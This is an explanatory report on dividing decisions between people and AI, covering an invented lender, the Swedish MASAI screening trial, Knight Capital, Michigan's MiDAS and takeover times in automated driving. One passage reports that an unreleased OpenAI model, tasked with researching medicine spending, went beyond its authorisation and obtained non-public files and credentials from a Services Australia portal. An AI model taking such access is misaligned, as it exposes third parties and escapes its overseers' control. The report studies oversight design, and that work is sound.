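An error costs the lender 500. If a review costs 10, then *r*/*L* is 10/500, or 0.02, so a review is worth its cost only when the machine's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than 2 percentage points. At 40 an hour, 10 pays for fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time, so the 520 hours a month allow 2,080 reviews. If more applications than that meet the condition, the lender should send its reviewers those where *m* exceeds *h* by the most, because reviewing them prevents the most errors.

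The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the lender counted a bad loan as worse than a lost customer, it would refer doubtful approvals more readily than doubtful refusals.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose the AI decides the 8,000 applications on which it is most reliable and gets 3 percent of them wrong, which is 240 errors. It would make 600 errors if it decided all 10,000, so the other 360 would fall among the 2,000 it passes to the reviewers, an error rate of 18 percent. The total number of errors depends on how many of those 2,000 the reviewers get wrong.

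| Arrangement (invented figures) | Errors by the AI | Errors by reviewers | Total errors | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 600 | – | 600 | 300,000 |
| Shared, reviewers wrong on 12% | 240 | 240 | 480 | 260,000 |
| Shared, reviewers wrong on 16% | 240 | 320 | 560 | 300,000 |
| Shared, reviewers wrong on 20% | 240 | 400 | 640 | 340,000 |

At 12 percent, sharing does better than both the AI alone and the human-led process, which left 548 errors. At 20 percent, the lender is paying for reviews that make the results worse. It breaks even at 16 percent, 2 points below the AI's 18 percent, which matches the formula.

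The lender can't tell which of these rows applies from the reviewers' overall error rate of 8 percent. If 240 of the reviewers' 800 errors fall on the hard 2,000, they are wrong on 12 percent of the hard applications and 7 percent of the rest. If 400 fall there, the rates are 20 percent and 5 percent. A manager who applied the 8 percent average to the 2,000 would expect 160 errors from the reviewers and 400 in total, which is too low in both cases. A manager who compared the overall rates of 6 and 8 percent might make the opposite mistake and dismiss the reviewers, even though they would be useful if they were wrong on only 12 percent of the hard applications.

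The lender has good reason to fear the higher rate. Punzi and colleagues warn that people may struggle with the same cases the model declines. An application with almost no financial history, for example, is hard for anyone to judge. They also note that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much a reject option helps when people and models actually work together. But the reviewers' 8 percent comes from dividing their hours among all 10,000 applications, which leaves three minutes for each, and they may notice more in fifteen. Before changing anything, the lender can test this by giving reviewers old loan applications of the kind the AI would pass to them, with fifteen minutes for each, and comparing their answers with how the loans turned out.

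### Learning to defer

The formula requires a value of *h* for each application. A lender that has only its reviewers' average could use 8 percent throughout, add the 2 points for the cost of review, and send reviewers every application on which the AI's chance of error exceeds 10 percent. This threshold is Chow's fixed cost. Learning to defer replaces the average with an estimate of how well people do on each kind of case. Four invented applicants show where the two methods differ.

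| Applicant | AI's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Fixed 10% threshold | Comparison with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter with irregular income | 45% | 20% | Pass on | Pass on |
| Newcomer with no credit record | 40% | 39% | Pass on | Keep |
| Clerk in a town with one large employer | 7% | 2% | Keep | Pass on |
| Nurse with a long, steady record | 2% | 5% | Keep | Keep |

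Reviewing the newcomer's application would cost the lender 10 and lower the chance of error by 1 point, which is worth 5. The AI is more confident about the clerk's application, but local reviewers know how the clerk's employer is doing, and their 5-point advantage is worth 25. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would wrongly send the newcomer's application for review instead of the clerk's.

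To train such a system, developers need past cases that include the details the model will see, the correct answer and the decision a person made. The training procedure looks for a predictor and a deferral policy that together minimise the total loss from the machine's errors on the cases it handles and people's errors on the cases it passes on. Developers can train the predictor first and add the deferral policy afterwards, or train both at once. Joint training lets the predictor concentrate on the cases it will handle, even if it does badly on those that go to people. Developers can also limit the number of cases that go to people, the expert time used, or differences in treatment between groups.

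The weak point is the record of human decisions. The training procedure treats the reviewers as fixed, but staff leave, and people who once had three minutes per file now have fifteen. The lender's records also lack outcomes for the applicants it refused. Once the system is running, reviewers see only the applications it passes to them, so the lender stops collecting evidence about how they would do on the rest, which it would need to update the policy.

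### When the machine is confident and wrong

The lender never observes *m* for an individual application and has only the model's estimate of it. Punzi and colleagues point out that ordinary training aims for correct predictions and neglects whether the model's confidence in them is accurate. A standard model must also choose among the answers it was built to give, even when an application resembles nothing in its training data.

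They distinguish two kinds of case that a model should decline. Ambiguous cases, like the carpenter's, lie near the boundary between two answers and can usually be identified by a low confidence score. Novel cases are unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence score for them can be high but meaningless.

Suppose 400 of the 8,000 applications that the AI keeps come from drivers who are paid through a new app. Their weekly deposits look like salaries, so the AI estimates a 3 percent chance of error, but it actually gets about 20 percent of them wrong. It makes 80 mistakes on this group instead of the expected 12, and no reviewer sees any of these applications. With reviewers getting 12 percent of the hard cases wrong, the lender's total rises from 480 errors to 548. That is the same total as when reviewers checked every recommendation, so sharing the cases no longer reduces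 errors.

Random checks would be slow to find the problem. After 2,000 reviews of fifteen minutes each, the lender has 20 hours left in the month, enough to check 80 of the applications that the AI kept. On average, four of them would come from drivers, with fewer than one mistake among the four. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong on 7 percent of the easier applications and the AI is wrong on 3 percent, a disagreement is more likely to be the reviewer's mistake.

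A better safeguard is to examine the application before looking at the model's confidence. Some of the methods in Punzi and colleagues' survey do this by measuring how far a case lies from the training examples and setting it aside if the distance is too great, whatever the predictor's output. The lender could also track whether the mix of applicants is changing, and check a sample from each group instead of from the whole pile, so that 400 drivers aren't overlooked among 8,000 applicants.

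The AI can also overestimate its chance of error. Easy applications then take up the reviewers' fifteen-minute slots and leave less time for the hard ones. Errors in these estimates can affect some groups more than others. Applicants with short credit histories, such as young people and recent immigrants, may go to reviewers far more often than others and then face longer waits and a different error rate.

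### Letting people set the boundary in advance

Under conditional delegation, people decide before the system starts which cases the machine may handle. The lender might allow its AI to decide applications from salaried people with two years of bank statements who want to borrow less than 5,000. All other applications would go to a reviewer, even if the AI's confidence is high. The drivers' applications would still reach the AI if the software classed their pay as a salary, but a manager who knew about the new app could exclude them with a one-line rule.

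Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, with 240 crowd workers acting as moderators of online comments. Each worker searched for keywords, watched how an AI classified the comments containing them, and kept the keywords for which it seemed reliable. The AI could then act only on comments that contained one of those keywords and that it classed as toxic.

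With the workers' rules, a larger share of the comments the AI flagged were really toxic. When the researchers had trained the AI on comments from the same community, the AI with the rules beat both the AI alone and a plain keyword filter. When they had trained it on comments from a different community, the rules still improved it because workers could find where it made fewer mistakes, but the keyword filter did better.

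The experiment's approach suits comment moderation better than lending. Lai and colleagues followed volunteer moderators' practice of leaving alone comments outside their rules, and did not try to catch every toxic comment. A lender, however, has to answer every applicant. If its rule lets the AI decide only a small share of cases, the reviewers again have only a few minutes per file. If the rule is broad, it may cover applicants whom the AI judges badly.

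The choice of method also determines who controls the sharing rule. A manager can set a confidence threshold, but developers change its effect whenever they retrain the model, because the same threshold then sends different applications to review. Under learning to defer, training produces the rule, so a manager can control it only through the costs, caps and past cases used in training. A conditional delegation rule is the easiest to oversee because a credit manager can write it in ordinary language and an auditor can read it. Whichever method it uses, the lender needs a named person who approves changes, a record of which version decided each application, and a test on old loans before a new version goes live.

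### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest trial of routing cases by machine score is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), in which the machine decided no case by itself. In the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard or to reading with AI support.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how software scored each scan in the AI group for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists were to look at the scan without the marks first. They were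 instructed to recall every woman in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the workload and the cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

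| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

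Readings fell by 44.2 percent and the radiologists found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it produced at most 20 percent more interval cancers than double reading. The estimate was 12 percent fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. This narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20 percent, but does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, so the effect of AI support on both is unknown.

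A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial provides no evidence for letting software clear low-risk women without human review. The software determined how much human attention each scan received, and people made the diagnosis. Radiologists in the AI group also had risk scores and marks to help them, so the trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of the routing.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. When the software failed to process a scan, which happened to 342 women, the scan went to two readers as usual. A lender could likewise send an application to a person whenever its AI returns no score.

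The lender wouldn't get the same savings, though, because MASAI reduced readings from a starting point of two per scan. If one reviewer decided each application and a second checked the riskiest tenth, the lender would need 11,000 readings a month instead of 10,000, with under three minutes for each.

Mammography also shows the limits of a routing score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the software version used in the trial with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. The share of interval cancers scored 10 stayed at about 45 percent, so more than half of those scans would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. Some of the tumours were probably too small to see at the time, but Lång and colleagues cite earlier research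 in which 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

The same comparison shows how the effect of a sharing rule can change without anyone editing the rule. A hospital that installed the newer version and kept "two readers for a score of 10" would send a different set of women to double reading. Whoever approves a software update therefore has some authority over the rule, and a hospital that leaves updates to its supplier hands over part of its oversight.

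### Sharing by step

The lender could instead divide the steps of each application between the AI and a reviewer. The AI might decide whether an application is complete, the reviewer might decide whether to lend, and the AI might then set the repayment schedule. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the reasoning behind such a design, which is that if people are better at some subtasks and the machine at others, each subtask should go to whichever does it better. They also cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. They were also more likely when the AI alone outperformed the person. The lender's AI outperforms its reviewers on average, so the lender needs evidence of which does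 better at each step before dividing the work this way.

Such evidence is harder to collect than it looks, because the steps depend on each other. If the AI misreads a bank statement, the reviewer decides whether to lend based on the wrong income. Good results for each step alone don't show whether the next person can notice an error from the previous step. The lender has to test the whole sequence, with some mistakes planted in the early steps, and make sure reviewers can open the original documents.

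Steps that look clerical can also decide the outcome. If the AI keeps returning an application as incomplete, no reviewer ever sees it, and the applicant gets no loan even though the lender's records show no refusal. This would show up in a count of how many applications drop out at each step, but not in a count of reviewers' decisions.

The sharing rule here is the workflow and the software permissions that enforce it. A process manager usually sets this rule, and an engineer can change it by giving the AI one more permission. If the lender let the AI send letters as well as draft them, it would move the right to carry out a decision from a person to a machine. Whoever is responsible for the loans must approve a change like that, even if it takes only a minute to make.

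### When the lead changes during the work

People and AI can't always divide a task neatly in advance. When a credit analyst and an AI agent prepare a large business loan, the agent might collect the accounts and the analyst might notice a strange payment. The agent then traces the payment, and the analyst decides what it means. Either may take the lead, so the sharing rule has to cover how the lead passes between them.

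In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", its term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days. People at the company still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Agents write code and run experiments but rarely do high-level planning.

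eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the figure covers only tasks with clearer outcomes.

Newer figures from the company suggest that agents' need for help is falling quickly. Agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention in October 2026, up from 13 percent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share doubled from 23 to 46 percent. The share also varied widely by activity, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the software that serves models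 to users. These rates are not directly comparable with the September figure, which counted interventions only among successful tasks.

All of these numbers come from OpenAI's own measurements. An intervention could mean that a researcher rescued a failing task, improved one that was going well, or interrupted one for no good reason. A task without any intervention may still have gone wrong, since TechRadar reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Help Net Security reports 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, and more researchers are running four or more agents at once. Some of the fall in interventions could therefore come from people having less time to notice that one is needed.

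Researchers can judge whether the lead passes at the right moments only if they know who ought to have it. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built such a task from a small maze. A language model and a person each controlled one figure, and the pair won when either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn. On each turn the model could move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The researchers placed the figures so that the model's route was two steps shorter, the person's was two steps shorter, or the two were equal.

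They first tested each model alone. GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B finished nearly every maze within ten turns, while the older Command R finished 22 percent. The models then played 480 games with people. The table gives the share of games in which the model handed the first turn to the person.

| Model | Model closer | Equal routes | Person closer | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
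| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 28.3% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Command R handed over more often when the routes were equal than when the person was closer, so its handoffs did not follow the person's advantage, even though its average makes it look like the most cooperative partner. The three stronger models involved the person less overall and mostly when it helped, though they still kept the first turn in about a fifth of the games in which the person had the shorter route. An organisation that sets a target for how often its agents consult people could reward behaviour like Command R's.

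The evidence is narrow. The human players were four of the researchers, the study tested only four models, and the models could work out from the map who was closer. An agent preparing a business loan has nothing comparable to show it what the analyst knows, so it may be much worse at recognising when to hand over.

On the first turn, no model gave the person the move without a suggestion. This was reasonable in the maze, because the model saw the whole layout and the person saw only the nearby squares. In an office it would recreate the problems of human-led review, because the analyst would take over a difficult question with the machine's answer already attached. The lender could use the human-first order here too, so that the agent hands over the documents but holds back its recommendation.

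The players in the maze also had no way to claim a turn. They could ignore a suggested direction, but the model chose when they moved, so it controlled how the work was shared as well as doing its own part. Researchers at OpenAI can step in. An analyst needs the same right and must be able to use it without waiting for the agent to ask, although taking over with only seconds to act creates other problems. The lender can also write some handovers into the rule, for instance by requiring the agent to stop when two documents show different incomes for a company. A manager, not the agent, should be able to remove that requirement, because an agent that could waive it would no longer be sharing the decision.

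## Machine-led decisions: the machine acts within limits people set

The invented lender could also let its AI decide all 10,000 applications a month and pay out the loans. Applicants would get an answer in seconds, and the reviewers could supervise the process instead of reading files. The AI's 600 mistakes would cost 300,000 a month, but only if it keeps working as it did in testing. If the software or its data goes wrong, no reviewer would check the decisions before they affect applicants, so the lender depends on controls it sets up beforehand.

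In *Losing the Loop*, an essay on military command, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe the same shift. As a system becomes more autonomous, people's authority moves from single actions to design, authorisation and limits. They add that risk rises when people become less engaged, not simply because autonomy increases, and that passive monitoring is not enough. The essay offers no data for this.

### The mandate

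A mandate sets out what the machine may decide, for whom and up to what amount. The lender's mandate might allow the AI to grant or refuse personal loans of up to 20,000 (another invented figure) to salaried and self-employed applicants. Business loans and applications from anyone with an open complaint against the lender would fall outside the mandate and go to a person as exceptions.

The mandate needs a limit on total lending, such as an amount per day, as well as a limit on each loan. Otherwise, a faulty system could make a thousand loans of 19,000 in an afternoon while keeping each one within its limit. The mandate should lapse when the lender installs a new version of the model or starts selling a new kind of loan, because the tests that justified it no longer apply. It should also name the person who may widen it, and that person's bonus should not depend on the number of loans.

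### Limits enforced outside the machine

If the 20,000 limit exists only in the AI's instructions, it holds only as long as the AI follows them. The lender can instead build the limit into its payment system, which would then refuse any larger transfer, whatever the AI decides. This works only if the AI has no permission to change the payment system's settings.

Software developers face the same choice with Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code. They can run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that isolates its tools so they can't do anything dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. External limits are also crude. A payment system can check the size of a loan but not whether the borrower will repay it, so the limit caps the damage from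 bad decisions without improving the decisions.

The American stockbroker Knight Capital lacked such limits when its automated router failed on 1 August 2012. The router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* traces the fault to a software update that a technician failed to copy to one of the servers. No second technician checked the work. The old code had once stopped the child orders when the parent order was filled, but Knight had moved that feature and never retested the code.

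The SEC, the US securities regulator, said in its order against Knight that the router sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. These resulted in more than 4 million trades, an average of almost 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a supervisor who noticed the problem after five minutes and needed another ten to shut the router down would still have lost about $150 million. People could not have reviewed individual trades that quickly, so only an automatic limit that worked as fast as the router could have kept the loss small.

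American brokers already had to have such limits. The SEC's market access rule, in effect since 2011, requires firms with direct market access to document and maintain risk controls. According to Mondaq, these must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's safeguards were inadequate and that it had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes, among other lessons, that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. The legal requirement to have limits did not protect Knight, so a lender should test its payment limit by sending a loan that exceeds it.

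### Monitoring the results

Suppose a credit bureau changes its data format and the lender's AI begins to misread the data, raising the AI's error rate from 6 to 30 percent. The AI decides about 333 applications a day, so it makes 80 more mistakes a day. If nobody notices for ten days, the fault adds 800 wrong decisions. These cost 400,000, more than all the AI's mistakes cost in a normal month.

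Borrowers may take months to default, so the lender needs earlier signs of the problem, such as the share of applications approved, the average loan size or the number of files with missing data. If the fault turned refusals into approvals, the approval rate would jump by 24 percentage points in a day, while chance alone would usually move it by less than 3 points. A fault that produced equal numbers of wrong approvals and wrong refusals would leave the rate unchanged, so someone would have to check a sample of individual decisions to find it.

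A warning also needs someone responsible for acting on it. Advisor.ca reports that before the market opened on the day of Knight's loss, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

In 2026, several AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, and one of these cases shows why finding out late is a problem. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model was supposed to research government spending on medicines using published statistics, but it also obtained non-public files from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia.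 OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

Documents that the government tabled in parliament, and that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, show how long each later step took.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
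| 10 September | OpenAI emails an agency inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* dates the access to 18 June, which makes the delay before the email one day longer. On either count, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. It found it only by searching old records after a different case in July. OpenAI then took about four more weeks to tell the agency, and the weakness in the portal stayed open to anyone else who might find it.

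The account was still incomplete after the extra weeks. The September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later public statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An OpenAI executive told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately.

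An official briefing had called the incident "low impact", and the direct damage does seem to have been small. But an agency that hears about a breach three months later has to search three months of logs to find out what else happened. Similarly, an applicant whom the lender's faulty AI refused on the first day couldn't ask for a new decision until the lender found the fault and told them.

### Acting unless vetoed, or only after consent

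Under a consent rule, the machine's decision takes effect only if a person approves it. Under a veto rule, it takes effect at the end of a waiting period unless a person blocks it. For example, if a lender has no reviewers at work, a consent rule stops all lending, while a veto rule lets every loan the AI approved go out.

Requiring consent for every application would make the lender human-led again, with three minutes per file. Consent makes sense for a few decisions that are large or hard to undo. A veto rule suits a large number of smaller ones, but it protects the individual case much less than it appears to. If the lender holds each decision for three days, about 1,000 are waiting at any time. The reviewers' 520 hours allow 69 fifteen-minute reviews a day, while the AI makes 333 decisions, so about four in five take effect unread. Holding them for a week would not change that, because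 the reviewers would have no more hours per application.

What a delay does buy is time to notice a fault that affects many decisions at once, since the lender can then block the whole waiting batch. If it takes *D* days to notice the fault and holds decisions for *H* days, the number of extra wrong decisions that take effect is

80 × (*D* − *H*)

or zero if the delay is at least as long as the time to notice. The table compares this with the lender's other options.

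| Control (invented figures) | Extra wrong decisions that take effect | Cost of those decisions | What the lender gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; fault noticed after ten days | 800 | 400,000 | – |
| Fault noticed after two days | 160 | 80,000 | Staff time for monitoring |
| AI limited to 200 decisions a day | 480 | 240,000 | 133 applications a day wait or go to reviewers |
| Three-day delay | 560 | 280,000 | Every applicant waits three days |
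| Three-day delay, fault noticed after two days | 0 | 0 | Both monitoring time and speed |

Faster detection is the most effective single measure, and it doesn't slow down any applicants. The delay works very well as a control, but only if monitoring is fast.

The cap helps here only because it is low enough to hold back ordinary business. A cap of 400 a day would do nothing, since this fault doesn't change the number of applications, but it would work well against a fault like Knight's, which multiplied the volume. The lender could set a loose cap to guard against runaway volume, with little effect on ordinary business, and rely on monitoring to catch other faults. The faster a machine has to act, the more its owner depends on automatic limits. Knight couldn't have held its orders for three days, or even three minutes, without giving up its business.

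### Supervising a run instead of approving each step

An AI agent may take hundreds of small actions to complete one task, so its user has to choose between consent and veto many times a day. By default, Claude Code asks for consent before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

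In early 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other developers had built on its models. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent, according to Blockchain News. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's summary, reposted by CFA UK as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, describes people who stop reviewing each action and instead step in when they need to.

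Part of the rise in interruptions is to be expected, because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. The Decoder plays down the increase, and even at 9 percent, the agent finishes about ten of every eleven turns without interruption. The study also notes that the default settings require manual approval, so some users may have changed the settings to suit their preferences. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) repeats this caveat. People who had bad experiences with the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session.

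The study suggests that experienced people don't find it worthwhile to approve every step, though these figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or what they missed. A design that relies on step-by-step approval will probably tire people or lead them to switch the safeguard off. An organisation would do better to plan to supervise the whole run. The supervisor needs a view of the agent's work that takes less time to read than the work takes to do, and must be able to interrupt without losing what the agent has finished. A sandbox or a payment limit can contain mistakes made when nobody is watching. Asking for consent remains useful for the few steps that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting records, and people are more likely to read the requests if those are the only ones they get.

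This kind of supervision gets harder as runs get longer, because attention tends to fade when there is little to do. Among the longest sessions in the study, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Programmers have an advantage over the lender's staff because they usually know what the finished code should do and can test it the same day.

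### The power to stop

The lender has to decide in advance who may stop the AI, and that person must be able to do it at once. If a supervisor first has to prove a fault or get a director to sign, the AI makes another 333 decisions for each day of delay. The stop also has to work when the AI itself fails. For example, the lender can cut off the AI's access to the payment system even if the AI no longer responds to commands.

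Some stops should be automatic. The lender could suspend the AI whenever the approval rate moves more than ten points from its usual level within a day. This will sometimes happen for harmless reasons, such as an advertising campaign that attracts different applicants. Managers will want to raise the threshold after a few false alarms, but they should probably tolerate them. Stopping the AI for a day during a real fault prevents 80 extra wrong decisions, which saves 40,000. If a day's wait costs the lender 10 per application in lost customers, a false alarm costs about 3,300, so the lender could accept twelve false alarms for every real fault that the trigger shortens by a day.

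While the AI is suspended, applications either wait or go to the reviewers, who would have three minutes for each and might be out of practice. The lender needs to choose between these options before any suspension, and to specify who can switch the AI back on and after which tests.

Stopping a machine also does not undo what it has already done. When Knight's router stopped, the firm was left holding about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Its loss came from these unwanted positions.

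### Reversing what the machine has done

The lender can reverse a wrong refusal more easily than a wrong payment. It can write to the applicant and offer the loan after all, although the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. It can't easily recall money it has paid out. This is a reason to apply the three-day delay to payments and let refusals go out immediately, with a simple way to contest them.

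The lender must be able to find faulty decisions to reverse them, so it has to record which version of the AI decided each application and keep the data the AI used. Ten days of faulty decisions come to 3,333 applications. Reviewers would need 833 hours to spend fifteen minutes on each, which is more than a month and a half of their entire time. If the lender has kept the data, it can correct it, run the repaired system on the same applications and send reviewers only the ones whose result changes. Reviewing about 800 of those would take 200 hours.

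Michigan's unemployment agency had to review and correct past fraud decisions on a large scale. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) identified supposed fraud by claimants and set their penalties. It decided many cases with no human review, and agency staff had some part in the others. The agency later re-examined both groups. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts for the fully automated cases, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures for the cases that involved staff.

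| | Decided by the computer alone | Decided with some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases re-examined | 22,427 | 14,454 of about 28,000 |
| Fraud findings that did not stand | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share that did not stand | 93.5% | 47.5% |

Having staff involved was a weak safeguard, because nearly half of the findings they had a part in did not hold up when reviewed. The error rate was about half as high with staff involved, but their involvement may not explain the difference. Nobody assigned the cases at random, and the ones that reached staff may have been different from the start. The second column also covers only about half of its group.

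The agency's list of reasons helps explain why. In 72 percent of the second group's reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and used the average to conclude that they had worked in a period for which they claimed no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. Reversals for all other reasons made up only about 13 percent of the cases reviewed. A clerk who applied the averaging rule carefully would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer, so the error lay in the mandate. A reversal does not always mean that the claimant was honest, because the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wage figures, which employers were often reluctant to do.

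The people accused had little chance to correct the errors. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given them proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Northern Express describes a woman who took a year and a half to clear her name. Her part-time employer paid her every two weeks, and she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she earned each week. The computer treated the mismatch as fraud, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

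Overturning a finding did not always undo its effects. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes a claimant whom the agency had cleared of fraud. The agency still took nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards a debt of almost $2,600, and it had already intercepted a $614 tax refund in 2017. The lender could make the same mistake if it corrected an applicant's file but left the refusal on record with a credit bureau, where the next lender's AI would find it.

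## When a person has to take over from the machine

In a takeover, a person assumes control of a task the machine is already doing. At the invented lender, this happens when a supervisor suspends the AI and the reviewers have to decide the day's 333 applications themselves. The reviewers have hours to understand the situation because an application can wait, while the driver of a car that steers itself may have only seconds.

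### The steps and the time they need

A takeover in a car starts when the driver notices a problem or the car's software detects one. If the software detects it first, it alerts the driver. The driver looks up, works out what is happening, chooses whether to brake or steer, and acts. Finally, the driver has to confirm that the automatic system is off and the car is responding.

Researchers call the period from the alert, or from the first visible danger, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking the takeover time. The action then needs time to work, since a car doesn't stop the moment someone presses the brake. A takeover can prevent harm only if

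delay before the alert + takeover time + time for the action to work < time from the first sign of the problem to the harm

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Liang, Calvert and van Lint report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

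Average takeover times vary so widely partly because people take longer when they are given more time. In the experiment with the slowest average, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took over after about 20 seconds. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, shows the same pattern over shorter periods.

| Time drivers had before the system's limit | Mean takeover time |
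|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

A short takeover time is not always a good sign, because drivers with little time tend to overreact and usually take over less smoothly than those with more time.

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through one takeover in the experiment, and when the alert sounded or vibrated instead of only appearing on a screen. Holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes delayed the takeover. Age had no consistent effect.

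Traffic can delay a takeover more than distraction does. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers who were not on the phone took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Other experiments have found that the time people need to put their hands back on the wheel hardly varies between situations, which suggests that most of the variation in takeover time comes from working out what to do.

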